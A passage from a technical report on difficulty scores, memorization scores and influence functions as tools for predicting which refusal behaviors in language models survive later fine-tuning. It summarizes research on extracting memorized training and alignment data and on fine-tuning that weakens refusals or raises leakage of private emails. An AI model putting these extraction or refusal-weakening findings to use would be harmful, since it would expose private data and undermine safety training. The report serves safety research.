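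AUM fails when the wrong labels are both common and systematic. In one test, the researchers gave 40% of the images in every CIFAR-10 class the label of the next class. Cleaning the data with AUM reduced the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while a network trained on just the correctly labeled images reached 10.8%. The method worked well with 20% systematic errors. Mistakes in safety data are probably often systematic. If annotators had written refusals for most harmless requests containing the word "kill", training on each of those examples would raise the margins of the others, and their margins would look normal.

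### Error norm and gradient norm

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted a score that was ready early in training. They proposed two, the gradient norm (GraNd) and the error L2-norm (EL2N):

$$\text{GraNd}_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,\ell(p(w_t, x), y)\big\|_2 \qquad\qquad \text{EL2N}_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|p(w_t, x) - y\big\|_2$$

Here $w_t$ are the weights at time $t$, $\ell$ is the loss, $p$ is the list of class probabilities, and $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The double bars mean the Euclidean length of a list of numbers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training runs. If a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the EL2N is about 0.37. If the first class is still correct but the network confidently picks the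 second, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the EL2N is about 1.31.

A training step moves the weights along the sum of the gradients in a batch, so leaving out one example removes only that example's gradient from the sum. This changes the loss on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the removed gradient, which is why GraNd uses that length as its score. An example with a small gradient can therefore have only a little influence on the others, but a large gradient doesn't guarantee a large influence, because large gradients may cancel out. EL2N approximates GraNd, takes less compute, and becomes accurate after a few epochs.

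Using EL2N scores computed early in training, Paul and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10, or the lowest-scoring quarter of CIFAR-100, without losing accuracy. When they kept only 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection also excluded the roughly 500 highest-scoring images, and it excluded more of them after they randomized 10% of the labels.

The first version of the paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training, on networks with random weights. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, confirmed the result for EL2N at epoch 20 but found that GraNd at initialization did no better than removing images at random. The original GraNd result came from a bug in a software library. Asking for checkpoint 0 loaded the latest checkpoint, so scores meant for an untrained network came from a trained one. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the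 paper and withdrawn the claim.

Kirsch's calculation for a linear classifier, which multiplies the input by a table of weights $W$, makes the failure easy to understand. The length of its gradient is

$$\|\nabla_W L\| = \|p - y\| \cdot \|x\|$$

which is the EL2N error times the size of the input. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so the first factor is about 0.95 for every image. What remains is $\|x\|$, the overall size of the pixel values, and ranking images by that size was no better than chance either. Safety training starts from a model that already has extensive training, so gradients at its first step could still carry useful information. Kirsch's result does not rule that out.

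### Prediction depth, variance of gradients and consistency

A deep network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a new internal representation. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) looked for the layer at which the network's answer is effectively fixed. After each layer, they found the 30 training examples with the most similar representations and took the most common label among them. An example's prediction depth is the first layer at which this label matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it in all later layers. Networks tended to learn examples with a small prediction depth earlier in training and to classify them by a larger margin.

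Variance of gradients (VoG), a score from Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, measures how much a network's sensitivity to each part of an image changes during training. As Paul and colleagues describe it, the researcher computes the gradient of the network's activations with respect to every pixel at $K$ checkpoints. If $g_{k,j}$ is the gradient for pixel $j$ at checkpoint $k$, $\bar{g}_j$ is its average over the checkpoints and $P$ is the number of pixels, then

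$$\text{VoG}(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(g_{k,j} - \bar{g}_j\big)^2$$

Text has no pixels, so a version for language models would need a substitute, such as the list of numbers the model uses to represent each token.

The consistency score, which Baldock and colleagues take from work by Jiang and others, is the only one here that asks how a network does on an example it never trained on:

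$$C(x, y) = \Pr_{S}\big[f_S(x) = y\big]$$

where $S$ is a random part of the training set that does not contain the example and $f_S$ is a network trained on $S$. An example with many similar neighbors scores near 1. Memorization scores build on the same idea by comparing networks that did and did not train on the example.

The costs of these scores differ by a factor of a hundred or more:

| Score | Training and computation needed | Sign of a hard example |
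|---|---|---|
| Confidence and variability | One run, logging a probability per epoch | Low confidence or high variability |
| AUM | About one run in total, as two half-length runs | Low or negative value |
| EL2N | The first epochs of about ten runs | High value |
| GraNd | The same, plus a separate gradient for each example | High value |
| Prediction depth | One trained network and its representations of the training set | Late layer |
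| VoG | One run, with gradients at several checkpoints | High value |
| Consistency | Many runs on different subsets (250 in Baldock and colleagues' experiments) | Low value |

A developer is unlikely to repeat a large model's safety training ten times, let alone 250 times, so the practical scores are those that need only a single run.

### Why an example is hard

A model can give an example's assigned label a low probability for several reasons. Maini and colleagues distinguished wrong labels, rare cases and complex patterns, and a question can also have more than one defensible answer. All four occur in safety data. An annotator may have paired a harmless request with a refusal, or the dataset may contain only two examples about an obscure poison. The harm in a request may become clear only when several innocent-looking steps are combined. And reasonable people disagree about how much a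 model should tell a worried parent about drugs.

A single difficulty score could rate a mislabeled example and a rare one as equally hard. The cause of the difficulty matters, though, because the second-split experiments showed that networks forget mislabeled examples sooner than rare ones.

EL2N and GraNd do not distinguish between the causes of a high score. Paul and colleagues found wrong labels, odd camera angles and unrepresentative members of a class among the highest-scoring examples. Confidence and variability separate these causes only partly. The hard-to-learn region of WinoGrande includes the sentence "Jason got into a deep financial hole, unlike Joel, because ___ managed their fortune poorly", which the dataset wrongly labels "Joel". It also includes a question about two men's alarm clocks for which either name is plausible. AUM is better at telling wrong labels from merely difficult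 examples, as long as the errors are not too common and systematic.

Baldock and colleagues went furthest by measuring prediction depth twice for each image, once with networks that had trained on it and once with networks that had not. The combination gives four types:

| | Low depth when trained on | High depth when trained on |
|---|---|---|
| **Low depth when held out** | Easy | Looks like a different class |
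| **High depth when held out** | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ambiguous even with the label |

Among the bird photographs in CIFAR-10, small garden birds were easy. Birds in flight against a blue sky looked like airplanes, and mislabeled images fall into the same type, since the network reaches a clear answer that differs from the label. Ostriches were ambiguous until the network was trained on their label. The last type contained both unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird, so even this method does not distinguish a rare case from a corrupted one. It also requires held-out networks, which takes far more compute than logging a single run, but no score from one ordinary run identifies all four causes.

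### Agreement between scores, seeds and architectures

The scores have very different formulas but rank examples similarly. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared ten of them on the CIFAR-10 training images. Eight, including AUM, EL2N, GraNd, VoG and the number of forgetting events, came from 40 runs of one small network, and the other two came from earlier work. Every pair of averaged scores had a rank correlation above 0.6. The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of all ten scores that captures the most variation, accounted for about 85% of the total and weighted every score almost equally.

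This result makes many earlier comparisons less informative. A correlation of 0.7 between a new score and an established one shows little, because nearly any two difficulty scores would correlate that strongly. A study of fragility would also gain little from testing ten of these scores instead of two or three. However, the comparison covers only scores for images in the training set. Kwok and colleagues suspect that a second dimension would appear for held-out images, as the two axes of Baldock and colleagues suggest, and Paul and colleagues found no correlation between memorization values and EL2N, GraNd or forgetting events.

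Scores for single examples are much less stable than these averages. Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over five runs, did the same with five other runs, and compared the two rankings. Depending on the score, the median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 images, or 3% to 10% of the dataset. When they split each ranking into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% of the images fell in different halves. Scores generally varied most from run to run for the hardest images, which matter most in a search for fragile behaviors. Merging the scores into one did not make them more stable.

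Difficulty scores also vary between random seeds on language data. Swayamdipta and colleagues report an average correlation of at least 0.75 between seeds on WinoGrande and call the measures fairly stable, but at 0.75, one run accounts for only about 56% of the variation in another. Averaging over the hundreds of examples that teach one safety behavior should remove much of this noise if the errors are largely independent across examples.

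Early papers also described difficulty as a property of the data that hardly depends on the network. Pleiss and colleagues found a rank correlation of 98% between AUM rankings from different architectures, and Paul and colleagues successfully used EL2N scores from one network to choose training data for another. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that many images keep their difficulty across architectures but found statistically significant shifts for many others. For most scores, the values for eight well-chosen images were enough to tell two types of network apart every time. These findings are compatible because a few thousand images can change rank without much effect on the overall correlation. But a warning score from a small model could be wrong about the examples whose difficulty differs between models.

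### Difficult preference pairs

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for a pair of answers is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. The implicit reward gap, $\Delta$, measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first defined difficulty as the learned step, the training step after which the gap for a held-out pair stays above 0.4. Across 40 runs, ten for each of four models, the models learned 300 held-out pairs in a similar order each time. Finding the learned step requires a test after every update, so they replaced it with a measure that takes less computation. They split the data into random halves, trained a model on each half and recorded its loss on the pairs in the other half. This validation loss, averaged over three repeats, had a correlation of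 0.92 to 0.93 with the average learned step.

The researchers then trained versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback-binarized and the smaller Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. In every case the models did better without the difficult pairs. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 general prompts and counts how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. Keeping only the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised this win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama. Some of the gain comes from longer answers, which judges tend to favor. Correcting for length shrinks the increases to 12.0 and 6.7 percentage points.

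Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed what the model can learn. Their evidence is that the share of the Argilla data that worked best for training rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion weights to 81% for one with 14 billion. They also tested whether wrong labels were the problem by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. That makes it unlikely that most of these pairs were mislabeled, but swapping also spoils the correct labels, so a sizable minority could still be wrong. The labels look doubtful in all three of the hardest pairs they print. In one, the prompt is a request to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer does this, while the preferred answer adds a long description of the Pacific coast.

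However, removing difficult pairs lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The score was 30.4% after ordinary DPO, 28.6% after training on the easiest 60% of pairs, and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues attribute the 14.5% score partly to the removal of mathematical pairs, many of which were difficult, and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. Filtering safety data this way might similarly raise average quality while removing the pairs that teach a model to refuse subtle requests.

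### A method that keeps the difficult pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They compute $\Delta$ for every pair and keep the 10% with the smallest values. Since the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, a smaller gap means a higher loss. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69, and a gap of −2 gives 2.13.

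They reason that the model learns more from these pairs. The gradient of the loss contains the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is 0.12 for a gap of 2 and 0.50 for a gap of 0, so training moves the weights more for a pair whose answers the model cannot yet tell apart. The argument assumes that gaps are not negative, but the selection rule also keeps pairs for which the scoring model favors the rejected answer, and some of those are presumably mislabeled.

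Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on the selected tenth of the data gave higher AlpacaEval 2.0 scores than training on the full dataset, by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points across all four datasets tested. A random tenth also beat the full dataset in three of the four, so part of that gain came from training on less data. The selected tenth beat the random tenth by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

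They also trained reward models and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. For all four datasets, the models trained on the selected tenth were 1.4 to 4.3 points more accurate on the safety questions than those trained on the full data. This is the closest either study comes to measuring a safety behavior, although a reward model grades answers rather than writing them.

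The experiments behind "drop the hard pairs" and "keep only the hard pairs" conflict less than the advice does, because they measure difficulty with different models. Gao and colleagues, who drop the hard pairs, score each pair with models that have the same starting point as the one they are about to train. Qi, Xu and Jin, who keep only the hard pairs, use a separate model that has already been through preference training. A pair whose two responses get similar scores from this stronger model may involve a fine distinction, while a pair that a half-trained model gets wrong may simply be too hard for that model.

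This can only be part of the explanation, because the two groups' rankings probably overlap. Both report that different models rank pairs similarly, and both used UltraFeedback with models of similar size. Qi, Xu and Jin include a baseline named after Gao and colleagues, but they describe it as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty. That is a different rule, so its poor results do not settle the question. A proper test would train one model on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth and a random tenth of one dataset, under both ways of scoring. Until someone runs it, Gao and colleagues have the stronger evidence for a model's own difficulty scores, because their effect is several times larger and appeared in four models.

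Both groups tested their models right after preference training and did not fine-tune them on other data to measure retention. A selection rule that improves the finished model could make its safety behaviors more durable, less durable or neither.

The reward gap does suggest a way to connect difficulty with fragility. If later training changes the weights by a small amount $\delta$, the new gap is roughly

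$$\Delta_{\text{after}} \approx \Delta + \nabla_\theta \Delta \cdot \delta$$

so a refusal with a small gap has less to lose before the gap turns negative. The second term can differ just as much between behaviors, however, and it depends on the later data, which the developer may never see. A negative gap also doesn't mean that the model will comply, because $\Delta$ compares the model with its own starting point and not the refusal with the harmful answer directly. A small gap at the end of safety training is thus a plausible warning sign, but testing it would require records of both the gaps and the refusals that survive later fine-tuning.

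## Memorization scores

A model may refuse a request for a poison recipe because it has learned to refuse such requests in general, or because that particular request was in its training data. The model's confidence can be the same in both cases. A memorization score distinguishes the two cases by comparing models that trained on an example with models that did not.

### Definition and cost

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the score for a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$:

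$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $h$ is a trained network, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$, and the probabilities are over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If 99% of networks trained with a photograph in the dataset label it correctly, but only 20% of networks trained without it do, its memorization score is 0.79. The first term is usually near 1 because networks usually fit almost all of their training examples, and the second term is close to the consistency score. Memorization is therefore typically about one minus consistency.

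Computing the score directly would mean retraining without each example in turn, many times over. A standard deviation below 0.1 takes roughly 100 runs per example, or five million runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead train a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Any one network then counts as "trained with" for the examples in its subset and "trained without" for the rest, so the same networks serve to score every example:

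$$\widehat{\text{mem}}(i) = \big(\text{share correct among networks with } i\big) - \big(\text{share correct among networks without } i\big)$$

They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 have trained on any given image and 1,200 have not, and by their formula the typical error is at most about 0.035. The method saves computation, but it estimates memorization in a dataset 70% as large, which is a slightly different quantity.

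Estimating memorization scores with less compute makes them less accurate. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer of a network, which was 720 times faster but found only 38 CIFAR-100 images with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method. For language models, *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models can give an estimate that is right on average but noisy. As with difficulty scores, averaging over many examples might make such estimates usable.

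About 32% of ImageNet examples had memorization scores of 0.3 or higher. Deleting them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, against 2.6 for deleting equally many random images, so memorized examples were more useful than average. In CIFAR-100, removing memorized training images that strongly affected particular test images lowered accuracy on those test images from 72% to 45%. By analogy, one training example about an obscure poison could be the only reason a model refuses related requests.

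A high memorization score, like a high difficulty score, does not show whether a behavior will last, because Feldman and Zhang found that the most memorized images included unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

### Counterfactual memorization and verbatim extraction

A language model has no single correct label to predict for a document. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the probability of the correct label with the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. A document's counterfactual memorization is the average share for models trained on it minus the average share for models not trained on it. For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents.

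Verbatim extraction tests whether a model can reproduce a training text. The tester usually supplies the opening of a document and checks whether the model's continuation matches the original. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a version called k-eidetic memorization, which covers strings that a tester can extract and that occur in at most $k$ training examples. A small $k$ excludes common phrases and leaves texts such as one person's phone number. They also warn that "exact memorization" is just accuracy at predicting the next token, so it cannot distinguish memorization from general skill.

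The counterfactual and extraction measures differ most on repeated text. One news collection contained many reports on stock options that differed little except in company, dates and prices. Two of these reports had counterfactual scores of about 0.036, whereas an unusual report in capital letters scored 0.65. Deleting one options report has little effect because the model can learn the same wording from the others. Among roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, the correlation between the counterfactual score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Extraction, by contrast, becomes more likely the more often a text appears in the training data.

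Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, created this situation on purpose. They took question-and-answer records and made four near-copies of some of them by changing one token in the answer. Then they trained 1,000 language models, giving each record or near-copy a one-half probability of being in each model's training set. They measured self-influence, defined here as counterfactual memorization computed from the loss, and compared the models' generated answers with the true ones.

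| | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of generated answer to true answer (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second-largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-copies were about five times more extractable, yet their self-influence was only about a third as high. Self-influence was lower because about 94% (15 in 16) of the models that did not train on a given record had still trained on at least one of its four near-copies. The last row gives the ratio between the effects of the two training records that most affect the model's answer. A ratio near 1 means that another record affects the answer almost as much as the record itself. This ratio separated the two groups better than self-influence did.

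Counterfactual scores can also be low because an example is too hard to learn. The hardest documents in the 2021 experiments scored low because even models trained on them predicted them badly. A refusal that every model produces without training on that example and a refusal that no model learns would therefore both score near zero. Reporting the average performance with and without the example in training, as well as the difference, distinguishes the two cases.

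Extraction results can change after further training. Chat models seldom recite training text under standard tests, but *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it through its public interface. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on facts that contained no personal information, and its recall of previously memorized email addresses rose from 0.155 to 0.370. A failed extraction test is therefore weak evidence that a model retained nothing of a text. The ChatGPT result also looks like another case of fragility, since further fine-tuning weakened a tendency against recitation that came from post-training.

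Models also differ in which texts they memorize. Feldman and Zhang found similar memorization scores for images across several network designs, but *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports no overlap between the examples memorized by three families of language models, Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3. Memorization scores for text may therefore transfer between models even less well than difficulty scores for images do.

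### Memorization of post-training data

Most of this research concerns pretraining text. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* notes that research on memorization through reinforcement learning is limited. It lists as an open problem whether properties of the data can predict which memorized fine-tuning examples will persist through reinforcement learning. This is close to the question of which safety behaviors will last.

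Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, compared memorization across the stages of post-training, using a set of Python programs. They counted an example as memorized if the model's completion differed from the original by at most a tenth of its length and a control model's completion differed by more. The control model had not trained on any of the programs.

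| Use of the examples in training | Share memorized |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Under 0.5% |
| Direct preference training | 18.2% and 19.5% |

The direct method was identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO. Like supervised fine-tuning, it trains the model on the text of each answer, whereas a reward model provides only a number. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the direct method ran on two Gemma models and the other stages on a Gemini model. On a second set of examples containing invented personal file paths, the memorization rate after direct preference training was only 0.6%. Memorization also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that data used in LoRA fine-tuning was highly resistant to extraction.

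Pappu and colleagues also measured something close to retention. Their model had memorized 319 programs after supervised fine-tuning, and 43% to 47% of them remained memorized after reinforcement learning without those programs. For the file paths, how often the model still reproduced them depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The fine-tuned model reproduced the paths in 54.8% of completions. After reinforcement learning, that rate was unchanged with a strong penalty but fell to 12.6% with a weak one.

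These rates depend on a strict definition of a match. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote both questions and answers. One output matched a post-training example except for a few multiple-choice options and some connecting text. The pair scored 0.70 out of 1 on character-by-character similarity, below the usual cutoff for memorization, but 0.99 on similarity of meaning. The researchers estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what they could extract. However, they did not compare OLMo 2 with a model trained without these examples, so some matches may be standard exercises that any capable model would write.

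Barbero and colleagues also got a model trained with reinforcement learning to recite some of its training questions exactly. This is surprising because this training rewards answers and does not directly teach the model to reproduce questions. The finding is compatible with the low rate Pappu and colleagues found, since a small fraction of a large dataset can still include many questions.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, for example against a math problem's solution. The model has no fixed answer to imitate, so the usual tests of memorization don't apply. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, compared how often each model and its earlier version solved a prompt, and how much the answers had changed. This distinguished training prompts from other prompts with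 an AUC of about 0.8, though it worked less well on prompts that the earlier model could already solve. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, found that such training can change a model's behavior on its training questions without a matching change in tests based on the probability of a reference solution. A memorization score based on the probability of a reference refusal could similarly miss what the model learned through reinforcement learning.

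A model can even memorize text that no dataset contains, because it wrote the text itself during training. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six models on factual questions and rewarded only the final answer. They collected false statements from the reasoning that had led to correct answers. In later multiple-choice tests, the models' recall of these statements rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. The rise was almost the same when a model had retracted the statement in the same piece of reasoning. For a complete log of safety training by reinforcement learning, developers would therefore need to save the model's answers and their rewards as well as the prompts.

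### A refusal learned collectively

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains 200 models, each on a random half of a safety dataset. Of the models that trained on a certain harmful prompt, 98% refuse it. Of the models that did not, 95% refuse it. The memorization score is

$$0.98 - 0.95 = 0.03$$

With about 100 models in each group, the standard error is roughly 0.026, so the score is hardly distinguishable from zero. The usual interpretation is that the models generalized this refusal rather than memorizing it, which seems to suggest that the behavior is robust.

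But all the refusals may consist of one stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A model that never trained on this prompt still saw that sentence after thousands of other prompts, so removing one example changes as little as removing one of the near-identical options reports. This situation is realistic. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models quickly learn to give a fixed refusal to unseen harmful prompts as well as trained ones, and that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful prompts share the same opening.

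Later training could remove such refusals all at once. If they begin with the same few tokens, any change to the weights that makes this opening less likely in general weakens every refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless questions with direct answers might have that effect, even with no harmful requests in the data. The individual scores would all be close to 0.03, so the developer could not use them to foresee the problem.

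*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides direct evidence that a stock refusal sentence has an effect of its own. Kim and Kim trained models on 256 safety examples, keeping the prompts the same but varying which parts of the response were included. Trained on both a refusal sentence and an explanation of the danger, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. Trained on the explanation alone, it answered 71%. Removing the refusal sentence left compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one benchmark and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. The shared sentence evidently made the model rely more on surface cues, but Kim and Kim did not test whether it also made the refusals easier to overwrite.

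It is an inference, then, and not a measured result, that example-level scores can miss a fragile template that a model learns from many examples together. If it is right, researchers need to measure memorization for the template or the whole behavior as well. They could leave out a group of examples $G$ instead of a single one:

$$\text{mem}(G, x) = \Pr[\text{refuses } x \mid \text{trained with } G] - \Pr[\text{refuses } x \mid \text{trained without } G]$$

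Let $G$ be the set of all examples that contain the stock sentence. If models trained without $G$ refuse the prompt 10% of the time, the group score is $0.98 - 0.10 = 0.88$, although the example's own score is 0.03. Pappu and colleagues made a similar comparison to save computation. Their control model had seen none of the programs under test, so patterns that the programs shared could count as memorized.

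A high group score would not prove fragility either, since any behavior a model learned only from its safety training would have one. To isolate the template's effect, a researcher could train two models on the same prompts, one with the stock refusal and one with varied refusals that address each request, then fine-tune both on the same harmless data. If the model trained on the stock refusal lost more of its refusals, the template would be a likely cause.

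## How data attribution links a behavior to training examples

Data attribution starts from a trained model and estimates, usually from gradients, how much each training example contributed to one of the model's behaviors. Researchers could use it to find the examples behind a refusal and see whether they are many and varied or nearly all alike. Computing a group memorization score, by contrast, requires researchers to suspect a group of examples in advance and train many models without it.

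### From a refusal to a ranking

Suppose a developer wants to know which safety examples taught a model to refuse a request for a poison recipe. Refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, which has no gradient, so the developer picks a number that changes smoothly with the model's weights, such as the loss on a refusal sentence given that request. The gradient of this number is called the target gradient.

The developer then computes the gradient of the loss on each training example. A training step moves the weights against an example's gradient, so if that gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target gradient, the step also makes the refusal more likely. The simplest measure of this similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Sorting by this score puts the examples that make the refusal most likely at the top and those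 that make it least likely at the bottom.

The ranking is an estimate, so the developer checks it by removing the top-ranked examples, retraining the model and testing whether the refusal weakens more than it does after removing the same number of random examples.

### Influence functions

The dot product describes a single training step. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate how the finished model would differ if one example had counted slightly more throughout training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. It starts from weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the average training loss $J$, so the gradient there is zero:

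$$\nabla J(\theta^*) = 0$$

Now give example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves by some amount $\Delta$, and at the new minimum the gradient of the new total is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta^* + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta^* + \Delta) = 0$$

For a small move, the first term is approximately $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives the curvature of the loss, or how fast its gradient changes as the weights move. Writing $g_z$ for the example's gradient, this leaves $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon g_z$, and therefore

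$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} g_z$$

The loss on the target changes by the dot product of its own gradient with $\Delta$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ and reversing the sign, so that a positive score means support, gives the influence:

$$I(z, \text{target}) = g_{\text{target}}^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

Adding a copy of an example to a dataset of $N$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, and removing one corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$. Papers differ on the sign of influence scores. This report uses the same convention as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), in which a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its answer.

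The inverse Hessian corrects for the curvature of the loss. One example can shift the minimum only a little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the weights that way would quickly make the model worse on the rest of the training data. A gradient of the same size shifts the minimum much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

The example model has two weights, a target gradient of $(1, -1)$, and a curvature of 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The last column adds 1 to both curvatures, a correction known as damping.

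| Training gradient | Plain dot product | With inverse Hessian | With damping of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −0.75 | −0.3 |

The second example has a dot product of zero, because its helpful push on the first weight cancels its harmful push on the second. But the first weight moves only a quarter as far as the second for the same push. The curvature-corrected score is $1/4 - 1 = -0.75$, so training on the example works against the target behavior.

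The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Large networks violate both assumptions, since many weight settings fit the data equally well and developers stop training early. The loss can then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, and the Hessian may not have an inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add damping. As the damping grows, the scores become proportional to plain dot products of gradients.

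These repairs also change what the formula estimates. It now describes roughly how the weights would change if training emphasized one example slightly more while a penalty kept the weights and the model's outputs close to their current values. Grosse and colleagues expect such a local estimate to miss larger reorganizations during training. An example that first taught a model to refuse could therefore show little influence when measured at the final checkpoint.

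### Cheaper versions

TracIn follows the target's loss through training and needs no Hessian. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with one training step on example $z$. If the step size is $\eta$, the weights change by $-\eta g_z$ and the target's loss falls by about $\eta\, g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_z$. An example's influence is the sum of these reductions over all the steps that used it. Since developers save only some checkpoints, the practical version adds up the dot products at those:

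$$\text{TracInCP}(z, \text{target}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(\text{target}, \theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights at checkpoint $i$. The ideal version of TracIn assumes one example per step and plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. Relying on a few checkpoints can also make the estimates less accurate, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

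Attribution results depend on which checkpoints are used. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. On CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint was better for finding mislabeled deer and frogs, and a later one was better for finding mislabeled trucks, probably because the network learned those classes at different times. A developer would probably need checkpoints from early in safety training to attribute a refusal that the model learned early.

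EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the curvature correction but reduces the computation and memory it requires. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and summarizes its curvature with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For this layer, the two matrices have about two million entries in total. The method then re-estimates how strong the curvature is in each direction. Grosse and colleagues used it on models with up to 52 billion weights.

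The gradients of the training examples also require a lot of computation and storage. Projection methods multiply each gradient by fixed random matrices, which shrinks it while preserving dot products on average, and store the result. The stored gradients can still take up a lot of space. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier projection method, LoGRA, needed 575 GiB for 232,585 training sequences with GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million weights.

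LoRIF (low-rank influence functions) further compresses the projected gradients by arranging each layer's gradient as a matrix and storing a few columns and rows whose products approximate it. With one column and one row, a 32-by-32 matrix shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 64. LoRIF also keeps curvature information only for the directions where curvature is strongest. Its score is a scaled dot product minus a correction for those directions.

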